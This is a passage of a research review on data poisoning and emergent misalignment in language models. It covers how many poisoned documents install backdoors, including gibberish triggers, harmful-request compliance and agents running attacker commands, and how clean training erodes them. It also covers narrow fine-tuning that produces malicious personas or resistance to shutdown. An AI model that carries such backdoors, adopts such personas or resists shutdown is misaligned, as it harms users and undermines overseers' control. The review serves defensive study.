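Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

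The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is easy to measure in a model that has only been through pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is only visible once the model has learned to refuse them. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote:

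perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every size. The 250 documents were a tiny part of the data:

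250 × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the 600M model's data

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% of the 13B model's data

Poisoned documents made up a share of the larger model's training data about 22 times smaller than the smaller model's. If the effect depended only on this share, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the effect of 250 on the smaller one.

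The behavior appeared abruptly during training. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and a partner in the study, published curves that plot the effect against the number of poisoned documents seen so far. In the 7B and 13B models, almost nothing happened for the first 100 to 125 documents. Perplexity after the trigger then climbed steeply and leveled off by the time the models had seen 200 to 300. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended roughly where the effect would have begun. The threshold is a number of exposures, not a mixing ratio (the fraction of the data that comes from one source).

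"Near-constant" is a fair but inexact description. With 250 documents, the 600M model learned the backdoor later than the others and ended with an increase of about 240, while the rest reached 400 or more. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes overlapped.

### Was it the count, or did bigger models make up for dilution?

In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might have happened to cancel out the effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues consider this possibility and cite 2024 work by Bowen and colleagues, who found larger models easier to poison.

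The extra runs with the smaller models help to separate the influence of model size from that of the share of poisoned text. For a 600M model, 500 poisoned documents in half the usual data works out to one every 12 million tokens on average, while 250 documents in twice the usual data works out to one every 96 million. The share of poisoned text differs eightfold at the same model size, yet the backdoor took effect after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in both cases.

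A second set of experiments varied the poisoned share more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it a different backdoor, switching from English to German after a trigger. Over 300 training steps with batches of 1,024 sequences, those shares amount to about 300 to 15,000 poisoned samples. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share.

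This is better evidence that the count itself matters, because the model never changed, but it covers only a short stretch of training. Even at 0.1%, the model saw about one poisoned sample per step on average, which left little time for forgetting. In the 13B model's run with 250 poisoned documents, about a billion tokens of other text separated one from the next.

Starting the poisoning later in pretraining didn't make Pythia harder to poison either. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, with the same learning rate. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well.

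The pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples it took. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β shows that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for any given success rate by

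ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / −ln 0.86 ≈ 3.4

So an attacker needs three or four extra examples when there is a hundred times as much data. The exact figure is not very reliable, since many formulas fit such data about equally well, but any formula that fits well would have to stay nearly constant as n grows.

The success rate for training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a separate fine-tuning study, also reports a roughly constant number of poisoned examples for both open and closed models.

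### Fewer samples per batch, more steps

The concentration of poisoned samples within batches did matter. In another set of Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches appeared. When each poisoned batch contained more poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor.

They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on the poisoned data. If poisoned samples make up 10% of each 1,024-sequence batch, 2,048 of them last about 20 steps. At 50%, they last four. All the gradients in a batch are computed from the same weights, so the hundredth poisoned sample can't build on what the model learned from the first, and mostly contributes a similar gradient.

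The Adam optimizer could add to this effect. It rescales updates, so once poisoned samples dominate the gradient, adding more of them enlarges the step by less.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo and one example per step, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, about six examples should have been enough, though the researchers tested only multiples of ten. Larger steps could replace some of the separate steps, but apparently not all.

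The hypothesis has not been tested directly, and the required number of steps can't be fixed, since four fully poisoned batches were enough for Pythia. Souly and colleagues saw the packing effect only when poisoned samples made up a large part of a batch, which they consider unlikely in a real attack. In the main experiment, nearly every poisoned document must have been the only one in its batch. The result could therefore equally reflect the number of separate updates or the number of documents, since both were close to 250.

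### Why the other text hardly mattered

At first it seems odd that a billion tokens of unrelated text between exposures interfered so little with learning the backdoor. In *Hubble*, by contrast, models recited inserted passages less well when the same number of copies made up a smaller share of the data.

A likely part of the answer is that the trigger was unique. Suppose training continues until the weights settle at the lowest loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned text:

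L = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_poisoned

ε is the poisoned share. If clean and poisoned text call for different predictions in the same situation, the best compromise depends on ε. But if the trigger never occurs in clean text, L_clean barely depends on what the model does after the trigger. The lowest loss on the mixture then includes the backdoor for any ε above zero, and the share affects only how long the model has to wait for enough exposures. This is close to the neutral case in which other training neither helps nor opposes a rare signal, whereas ordinary episodes might well oppose the lesson of a reward conflict.

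Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the opposite situation. They corrupted part of the pretraining data at random, without aiming at a backdoor, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. There, clean and corrupted text compete over the same predictions. The relative rise in perplexity followed a power law in the poisoned share,

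Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. At a fixed length of training, the share and the count rise together, so the measurements alone can't show which of them matters. The mixture formula is a reason to think it is the share.

Another theoretical account focuses on how easily a network can devote some of its capacity to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. If the neuron's features are fixed, a trigger must be ten times as strong to offset a hundredfold cut in the poisoned share of the data. If the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. This may help explain why dilution has so little effect in real networks, but it doesn't explain why a constant number of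 poisoned documents would be enough, because the poisoned share still matters in their model.

Uniqueness may not be essential. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the poisoned text favored one well-known company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and ordinary web text mentions both. The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favoring the promoted company. They reported the poisoned share, but multiplying it by the size of each dataset gives the amount of poisoned text:

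| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

At the same poisoned share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as much as the smaller one. When the two models saw about the same amount of poisoned text, they shifted by similar amounts despite a tenfold difference in share. The other model sizes fit this pattern fairly well. But as in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the larger model may have learned more from each exposure. The effect also grew gradually here, with no sign of a threshold, perhaps because comparing two probabilities reveals changes too small to show up in what a model writes.

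A harder test would hold the number of poisoned examples fixed and add clean examples that closely resemble them. The Llama experiments instead increased the clean data to 100,000 examples, mostly harmless questions and answers. The clean examples closest to the poisoned ones were harmful requests that the model refused, and Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples.

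In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as a software agent and to add one unauthorized command whenever the date in its instructions fell in a particular year. The clean examples involved the same kinds of tasks with earlier dates. Over 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181.

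Again, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor counted as learned if the model acted on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, chance had a large effect. Four runs with identical settings ended with almost the same training loss, but the resulting models acted on anywhere from 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests.

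The balance between poisoned and clean examples still affected when the model showed the behavior. Where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the behavior on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Clean data did little to stop the model from learning the behavior, but the model learned from it to confine the behavior to the right dates. A model may therefore be especially likely to learn a rare signal as a narrow exception when contrasting examples surround it.

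### Erosion by clean training

The number of exposures needed to install a behavior doesn't determine how long it lasts. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia using different arrangements of the poisoned samples, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Every version responded to the trigger almost every time at the start of clean training, but the backdoor then slowly weakened at a rate that depended on the arrangement. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three arrangements and did not draw a general rule from them.

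In a separate run, only five batches near the end of pretraining were poisoned. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last. At first the model also reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon ended this, well before it removed the backdoor itself.

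Clean data weakened the backdoor more during fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero. The number of poisoned examples predicts success only if they are spread through training or come late enough that subsequent clean data doesn't remove the backdoor.

Llama also needed more poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning when they followed 10,000 clean examples than when they followed 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the earlier training somehow moved the weights to a place from which the behavior was harder to learn.

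Training aimed at the unwanted behavior weakened the backdoor much faster than training on unrelated text. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned to switch languages from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. Corrective examples can apparently weaken a behavior about as efficiently as poisoned examples can install it, even though the corrective examples never included the trigger.

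This was a small test with a stand-in for harmful behavior, so it doesn't show what a developer's full post-training would do. Other results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that made models output gibberish mostly survived fine-tuning and preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers), while backdoors that made models obey harmful requests mostly didn't. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training switched off a backdoor learned in the preceding fine-tuning stage.

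In larger models, fine-tuning on clean chat data removed more of the company preferences studied by Graf and colleagues. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the 65M model kept about 40% of the preference shift and the 1.3B model about 14%. If larger models learn more from rare examples, they may also learn more from the examples that correct them.

### More complex behaviors and larger models

Producing gibberish in response to a trigger is a very simple behavior to learn, because the model only has to recognize one phrase, and almost any nonsensical continuation will do. Souly and colleagues did not settle whether more complex behaviors need more data, and later work suggests that they can need far more.

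In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a certain cue appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then put them through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts contained the command.

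In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the command never appeared after post-training. With 2,500 documents, the success rate was at most 1.4%. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, it reached 92.7% for the 4B model with the more effective of two triggers.

Neither the count nor the share predicted the results in between. With 50,000 documents and the other trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, which had the highest poisoned share, 20.8% for the middle one, and 0.8% for the largest. Each result came from a single run, and even at 0.1% the success rate varied widely between random seeds, so much of the irregularity may be noise.

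Complexity alone may not explain why 250 documents failed. Hu and colleagues measured the behavior after post-training, in a chat format that the poisoned documents never used, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during pretraining. In some runs, the models may have learned an association that later training erased or that never carried over to the chat format.

The runs at 0.1% allow a cleaner comparison of model sizes, because all three models trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. With the more effective trigger, the average success rate after all the training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. This large effect of size makes it more plausible that larger models' greater efficiency offset some of the dilution in the original 72 models.

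However, *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B largely resisted a backdoor that made most of the other models misclassify text, yet it was among the most susceptible to one that stopped models from refusing requests.

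## Facts that are not learned below a threshold frequency

A language model can learn a simple backdoor from 250 documents, but in another experiment, a model that had trained on each of 320,000 short biographies about 3,000 times could recall almost nothing from them. In that experiment, described in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), models learned almost no facts from the biographies until the biographies made up a large enough fraction of the training data.

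### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They picked each detail at random, so a model could only get it right by memorizing it. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences had a new order and new wording. The researchers mixed the biographies with web text and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

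To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match. Random guesses would be right about 0.4% of the time. Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, got these results:

| Mixing ratio of the biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
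| 0.3 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The jump was sharper for models with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies. Their accuracy was no better than guessing at ratios up to 0.3, then reached about 80% at 0.4. Accuracy also jumped as model size increased at a fixed ratio. Gu and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions. The same jumps appear in the loss on biographies, so the strictness of the recall test does not cause them.

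A fact can be rare in the training data even when its source makes up a quarter of that data. If the source consists of 320,000 biographies, each one accounts for less than a millionth of the training data on average.

### Exposures and frequency

Gu and colleagues found that accuracy at a ratio of 0.2 stayed near zero even with much longer training. They trained the 70M model 16 times as long and the 410M model four times as long, which gave about 3,000 exposures per biography for the smaller model and 200 for the larger one. In the runs of ordinary length at a ratio of 0.4, the 70M model had reached 40% accuracy after about 400 exposures, and the 410M model had reached 80% after about 100.

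At high mixing ratios r, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/r, so a constant number of exposures was enough, as with the backdoors. Below about 0.4, the time needed rose much faster as r fell. At 0.25, it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

A much smaller number of exposures worked for Lu and Zhang (2026), who studied low-precision training in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They trained a model with 42.5 million parameters on a billion tokens, of which biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2%. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, but its recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. (They scored only the first token of each answer, but scoring the whole answer hardly changed their comparisons.)

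These results fit together better if we convert exposures into frequencies:

| Model | Exposures per biography | One exposure per | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 70M, ratio 0.2 | 3,000 | 170 million tokens | near zero |
| Gu and colleagues, 70M, ratio 0.4 | 400 | 80 million tokens | 40% |
| Lu and Zhang, 42.5M | 10 to 100 | 100 million to 10 million tokens | 20% to 80% |

For models of about this size, the threshold seems to be around one exposure per 100 million tokens. The two studies' close agreement may be partly luck, since they used different numbers of facts and very different lengths of training. But the total number of exposures is clearly a poor guide here to whether a model learns a fact, because 3,000 exposures failed in one case and 100 succeeded in another.

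The number of separate updates doesn't explain the results either. When Gu and colleagues changed the batch size but kept the number of passes through the biographies the same, accuracy changed only slightly.

### Competition for capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the limited amount of information a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on invented facts and estimated that they can store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times, or about 1 bit when each appears 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70M model could store about 140 million bits. Gu and colleagues' 320,000 biographies contain about 46 bits of detail each, or about 15 million bits in total. The model could store all of them, but it can also use that capacity to get better at predicting web text.

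Suppose that a fully trained model stores whatever lowers its total loss the most. One bit of capacity spent on a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. If p is the probability that a given fact comes up in the biography data, its probability in the whole mixture is r × p. The same bit of capacity could instead lower the loss on web text by some average amount w, and web text makes up 1 − r of the mixture. The model should therefore ignore the biographies as long as

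r × p < (1 − r) × w

In an invented example, a source contains 1,000 equally common facts, so p is 0.001, and w is 0.0002. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, a bit of capacity used for facts saves 0.0001 and a bit used for web text saves 0.00018, so the model learns no facts. At a ratio of 0.2, the savings are 0.0002 and 0.00016, so the model does better to store facts. The change occurs at a ratio of one sixth, and it is abrupt because the facts are equally common and so become worth storing at about the same point. Longer training does not change these numbers.

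A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from using additional capacity on that text. If this lowers w to 0.0001, facts become worth storing even at a ratio of 0.1.

The loss on web text tends to fall as a power law in model size. From this, Gu and colleagues derived a threshold for how common a single fact has to be:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

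M is the model's capacity, which they take to be proportional to its size, and α is the exponent of the power law for web text. They tested this on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies, which together made up only 1% of the data. The measured exponent was 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare. The models learned the most common biographies despite the source's small share of the data, so the threshold depends on how often each fact appears rather than on that share.

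The public Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models showed a similar trend on questions about Wikipedia topics, where page views served as a rough measure of how common each fact was. Wei and colleagues also found that a large model can learn facts from few exposures. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, filled in missing details about invented people almost perfectly after training on 16 copies of a biography, but only when the prompt included much of the rest of the biography.

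Limited capacity can't explain every threshold that Gu and colleagues found. They trained their 2.8B and 6.9B models on 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies respectively. Those models can hardly have reached their capacity, but they still showed a jump in learning as the mixing ratio rose. A minimum number of exposures might explain the jump, since a higher ratio also meant more exposures in these short runs.

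Learning is sometimes more gradual. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the performance of models with 360 million parameters on multiple-choice questions about invented facts improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in real data, because some kinds of knowledge are harder to learn than others and each may have its own threshold.

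### Teaching more with fewer or shorter facts

When facts are too rare to be learned, dropping some of them can make the rest frequent enough. In the invented example, keeping half of the 1,000 facts at a ratio of 0.1 doubles p to 0.002. A bit used for facts then saves 0.0002, compared with 0.00018 for web text.

At a ratio of 0.2, the 410M model did no better than guessing when trained on all 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues randomly discarded half of them and repeated the rest more often, the model could recall 37% of the details in the original set. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised recall to 40%, but keeping 62.5% lowered it to 1.2%, presumably because each biography had again become too rare.

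They also tried writing the facts more compactly. To the opening paragraphs of 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies and their paraphrases, they added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. All the biographical text together stayed at 10% of the training data, but because the short entries use few tokens, each fact could appear more often within that share. When the added entries amounted to 30% of the original biography text, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many birth dates. Like dropping facts, this raises p without reducing the share of web text.

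Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model learns fewer of them than its capacity allows. The shortfall was worse when some facts were much more common than others. These results support training on fewer facts.

### Why the backdoors needed only a constant count

Some of the apparent conflict with the poisoning results comes from how Souly and colleagues set up their main comparison, where the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size. If Gu and colleagues' power law also applied to backdoors, the number of exposures needed would be

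threshold frequency × amount of data ∝ M^(−1.152) × M = M^(−0.152)

This falls by less than 40% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so a threshold frequency could look like a near-constant count in that comparison. But a threshold frequency can't explain the experiments that added clean data without changing the model, where the number of poisoned examples still predicted the result.

One likely reason is that the poisoned documents all taught the same rule, whereas each biography taught different facts. A rule that takes little capacity and becomes more useful with every document should be worth storing at a much lower frequency. Dropping facts worked, which is direct evidence that the number of separate things to learn matters.

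Gu and colleagues also tested single rules. They taught models to find the largest of 30 numbers, with so many possible lists that memorizing the answers would be useless. A 70M model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01% of its training tokens. Still, there was a threshold in both model size and mixing ratio, so even a single rule can be too rare to learn. (A higher ratio also added other mathematical text, which may have helped.)

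The backdoored models may also have had more spare capacity, though this is conjecture. Souly and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Gu and colleagues' 70M models got about 460 in the ordinary runs and 7,300 in the longest. Poisoning a small model that has trained for that long would test this. If the capacity argument is right, a backdoor should also fail once it is rare enough, because learning it would reduce the model's loss less than using the same capacity for other text.

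A unique trigger could also help. Allen-Zhu and Li tested something similar by filling seven eighths of the training data with junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people so large that most never appeared. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. Starting every useful biography with a special token raised this to half. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce the amount stored.

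This shows that a cue can protect learning from competing data, but Gu and colleagues may have studied a different problem. After 1,000 exposures, the models had nearly caught up even without the special token. Storing facts about people who would almost never appear again could hardly lower the loss, so the junk data probably slowed learning rather than permanently taking up capacity. A unique cue also isn't always enough. Each person in Gu and colleagues' biographies had a unique full name, though it was made of names that other people shared, and the models still failed to learn about them.

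A direct comparison of facts and backdoors would train one model on matched amounts of both. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on both in a single run. The model answered 25% of questions about invented facts correctly and leaked much more of its prompts when a trigger was present. But the poisoning experiments used about nine times as many tokens as the facts, and the researchers kept adjusting how often the facts appeared to make sure the model learned them. The run therefore doesn't show which of the two needs less data.

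### A rule for many different situations

"Ignore what happens after the episode" is a single rule that every reward conflict could, in principle, teach. In that respect it is like a backdoor, or like finding the largest number in a list. A model could learn it even if each kind of conflict were very rare, because every conflict would add to the benefit of learning the same rule.

But reward conflicts have no shared trigger. Hiding a reward hack in a confession looks quite different from neglecting a subtask to fix another copy's bug. A model might learn a separate exception for each situation, and each exception would then have to be common enough on its own to be learned, as with the biographies. Storing exceptions may take less capacity than changing a general goal if there are only a few kinds of conflict, but more if there are many. The variety of conflicts would then matter as well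 as their number.

The capacity argument may not apply to reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues' theory is about models trained to predict text until they make the best use of their capacity. A reward gives a model much less information than a page of text does, so a model may never run short of capacity for reward conflicts.

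## Small fine-tuning sets that shift behavior broadly

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) reported that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that a small dataset on one subject can also make a model behave badly on others.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

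How common the behavior is depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026), so 6% is probably the better guide to how widely the behavior spread.

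In a control experiment, the requests asked for the same flawed code as material for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, even though the model was learning to write nearly the same text. The misalignment must therefore have depended on both the flawed code and what the request implied about the writer's reasons for producing it.

Betley and colleagues also varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the number of training steps the same. Models trained on fewer distinct examples, repeated more often, were less misaligned. This may be because a model can memorize a few pieces of code through repetition, so a broader change in its behavior would reduce the training loss less.

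Some examples also matter more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which fifth it was. So even a count of distinct examples only roughly measures a signal's strength.

The 6,000 examples were few compared with the pretraining data, but they made up the entire fine-tuning set. The experiment therefore shows what a small number of examples can do on their own, but not what they can do as a small share of a larger set.

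### A persona from a few hundred answers

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues used much smaller datasets, in which each answer looked harmless by itself. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list their sizes:

| Training answers | Examples | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated names of American birds | 208 | Answers unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century |
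| Cities that used to be German | 362 | Answers as if in Germany between the 1910s and 1940s |
| Personal details that match Hitler's biography | 90 | Takes on Hitler's persona |
| Israeli dishes, when the date is in 2027 | 400 | Favors Israel when the date is in 2027 or 2028 |
| Goals of the kind Terminator in the later films | 208 | Adopts the violent Terminator's goals when told it is 1984 |

The bird names came from a book published in 1838. After learning them, GPT-4.1 named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

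The Hitler dataset contained biographical answers, such as "Wagner" to a question about a favorite composer, that identify Hitler only when taken together. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the full training set also had 3,000 ordinary examples, so the biographical answers made up about 3% of it. The persona appeared when a prompt included a distinctive formatting instruction, which worked as a trigger.

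The Terminator model has an inductive backdoor, meaning that its fine-tuning data contains neither the trigger nor the behavior. The dates in that data ran from 1995 to 2020, so the meaning of 1984, the year of the first film, had to come from the model's earlier training.

This prior knowledge helps explain why 90 answers about one man could change GPT-4.1's behavior so broadly when Gu and colleagues' small models failed to learn 320,000 random biographies. The small models had to store every detail, whereas GPT-4.1 already had information about Hitler and only had to learn which person the answers described. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), however many answers follow from that choice.

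Weaker models may not make the connection as easily. Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that the bird names had a much smaller effect on open models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 600 examples that paired the old names with varied requests. When no modern bird names were mixed into the data, at most 10% of the models' answers showed a 19th-century persona.

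Even fewer examples can be enough if researchers search for the right ones. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to produce 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. The datasets look like ordinary training data, but each made a small model more likely to show an unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown. When machine learning researchers tried to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

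Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that raised the behavior above its usual rate, and a slight increase could be enough. Their collection therefore doesn't show how often 150 ordinary examples have a side effect. Such side effects do happen by accident, though, and they cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

### Why a general change might be cheaper

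The leading explanation is that the model can already represent the new character before fine-tuning. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model has to represent what kind of person is writing. Assistant training then makes a helpful character the default. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a version of this account called the persona selection model, in which fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens malicious traits that the model learned in pretraining.

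A malicious assistant would probably hand over insecure code without a warning, so making the model more like that assistant raises the probability of all 6,000 answers at once. In the teaching control, the user wants flawed code for a class. A helpful assistant would write that code too, so the model can fit the examples without changing character, which explains the control's result well.

The data would also fit a narrower rule, under which the model writes insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behaves as before. The training set contains no questions unrelated to code, so training never penalizes the broader change, just as it never penalized Carlsmith's gold-coin model for having a goal that extends over all time.

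If both solutions fit, the outcome may depend on which one lowers the loss faster. Suppose that training moves the weights a distance a in a general direction, which changes the model's character, and a distance b in a narrow direction at a right angle to it, which changes only its code. For small changes,

loss ≈ starting loss − G × a − N × b

G and N are how much the loss falls per unit of movement in each direction. Gradient descent moves the weights along each direction in proportion to that slope, so

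a / b = G / N

If the general direction lowers the loss three times as much as the narrow direction for the same distance moved, the weights initially move three times as far along it. The general direction therefore produces 3 × 3 = 9 times as much of the early improvement. Once the general change has lowered the loss, a narrow rule can reduce it less.

Soligo and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). To get a narrow one, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow training data, as Hao and Andrews summarize in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a January 2026 post. It also lowered the loss more for a given amount of change to the weights and was more stable when the researchers disturbed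 the weights slightly.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty. They trained one model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell. None of the 29 schedules combined an equal or lower training loss with clearly better behavior on other subjects. This fits with the general solution being the default, although changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to look for another one.

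### Removing and adding a persona

In July 2026, Nadaf tested whether a harmful persona exists in a model before fine-tuning and whether emergent misalignment depends on it. Nadaf had the open chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answer twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer's words were identical, differences in the model's internal activations should reflect who seemed to be speaking.

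Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and reduced each subject's differences to four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The persona subspace is the part that the sets of directions for different subjects share. On a scale from 0 to 1, these sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

Fine-tuning the model on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to a broad set of questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions barely changed it, at 27.5%. The more strongly Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, the more misaligned answers the model gave, up to 45.4%.

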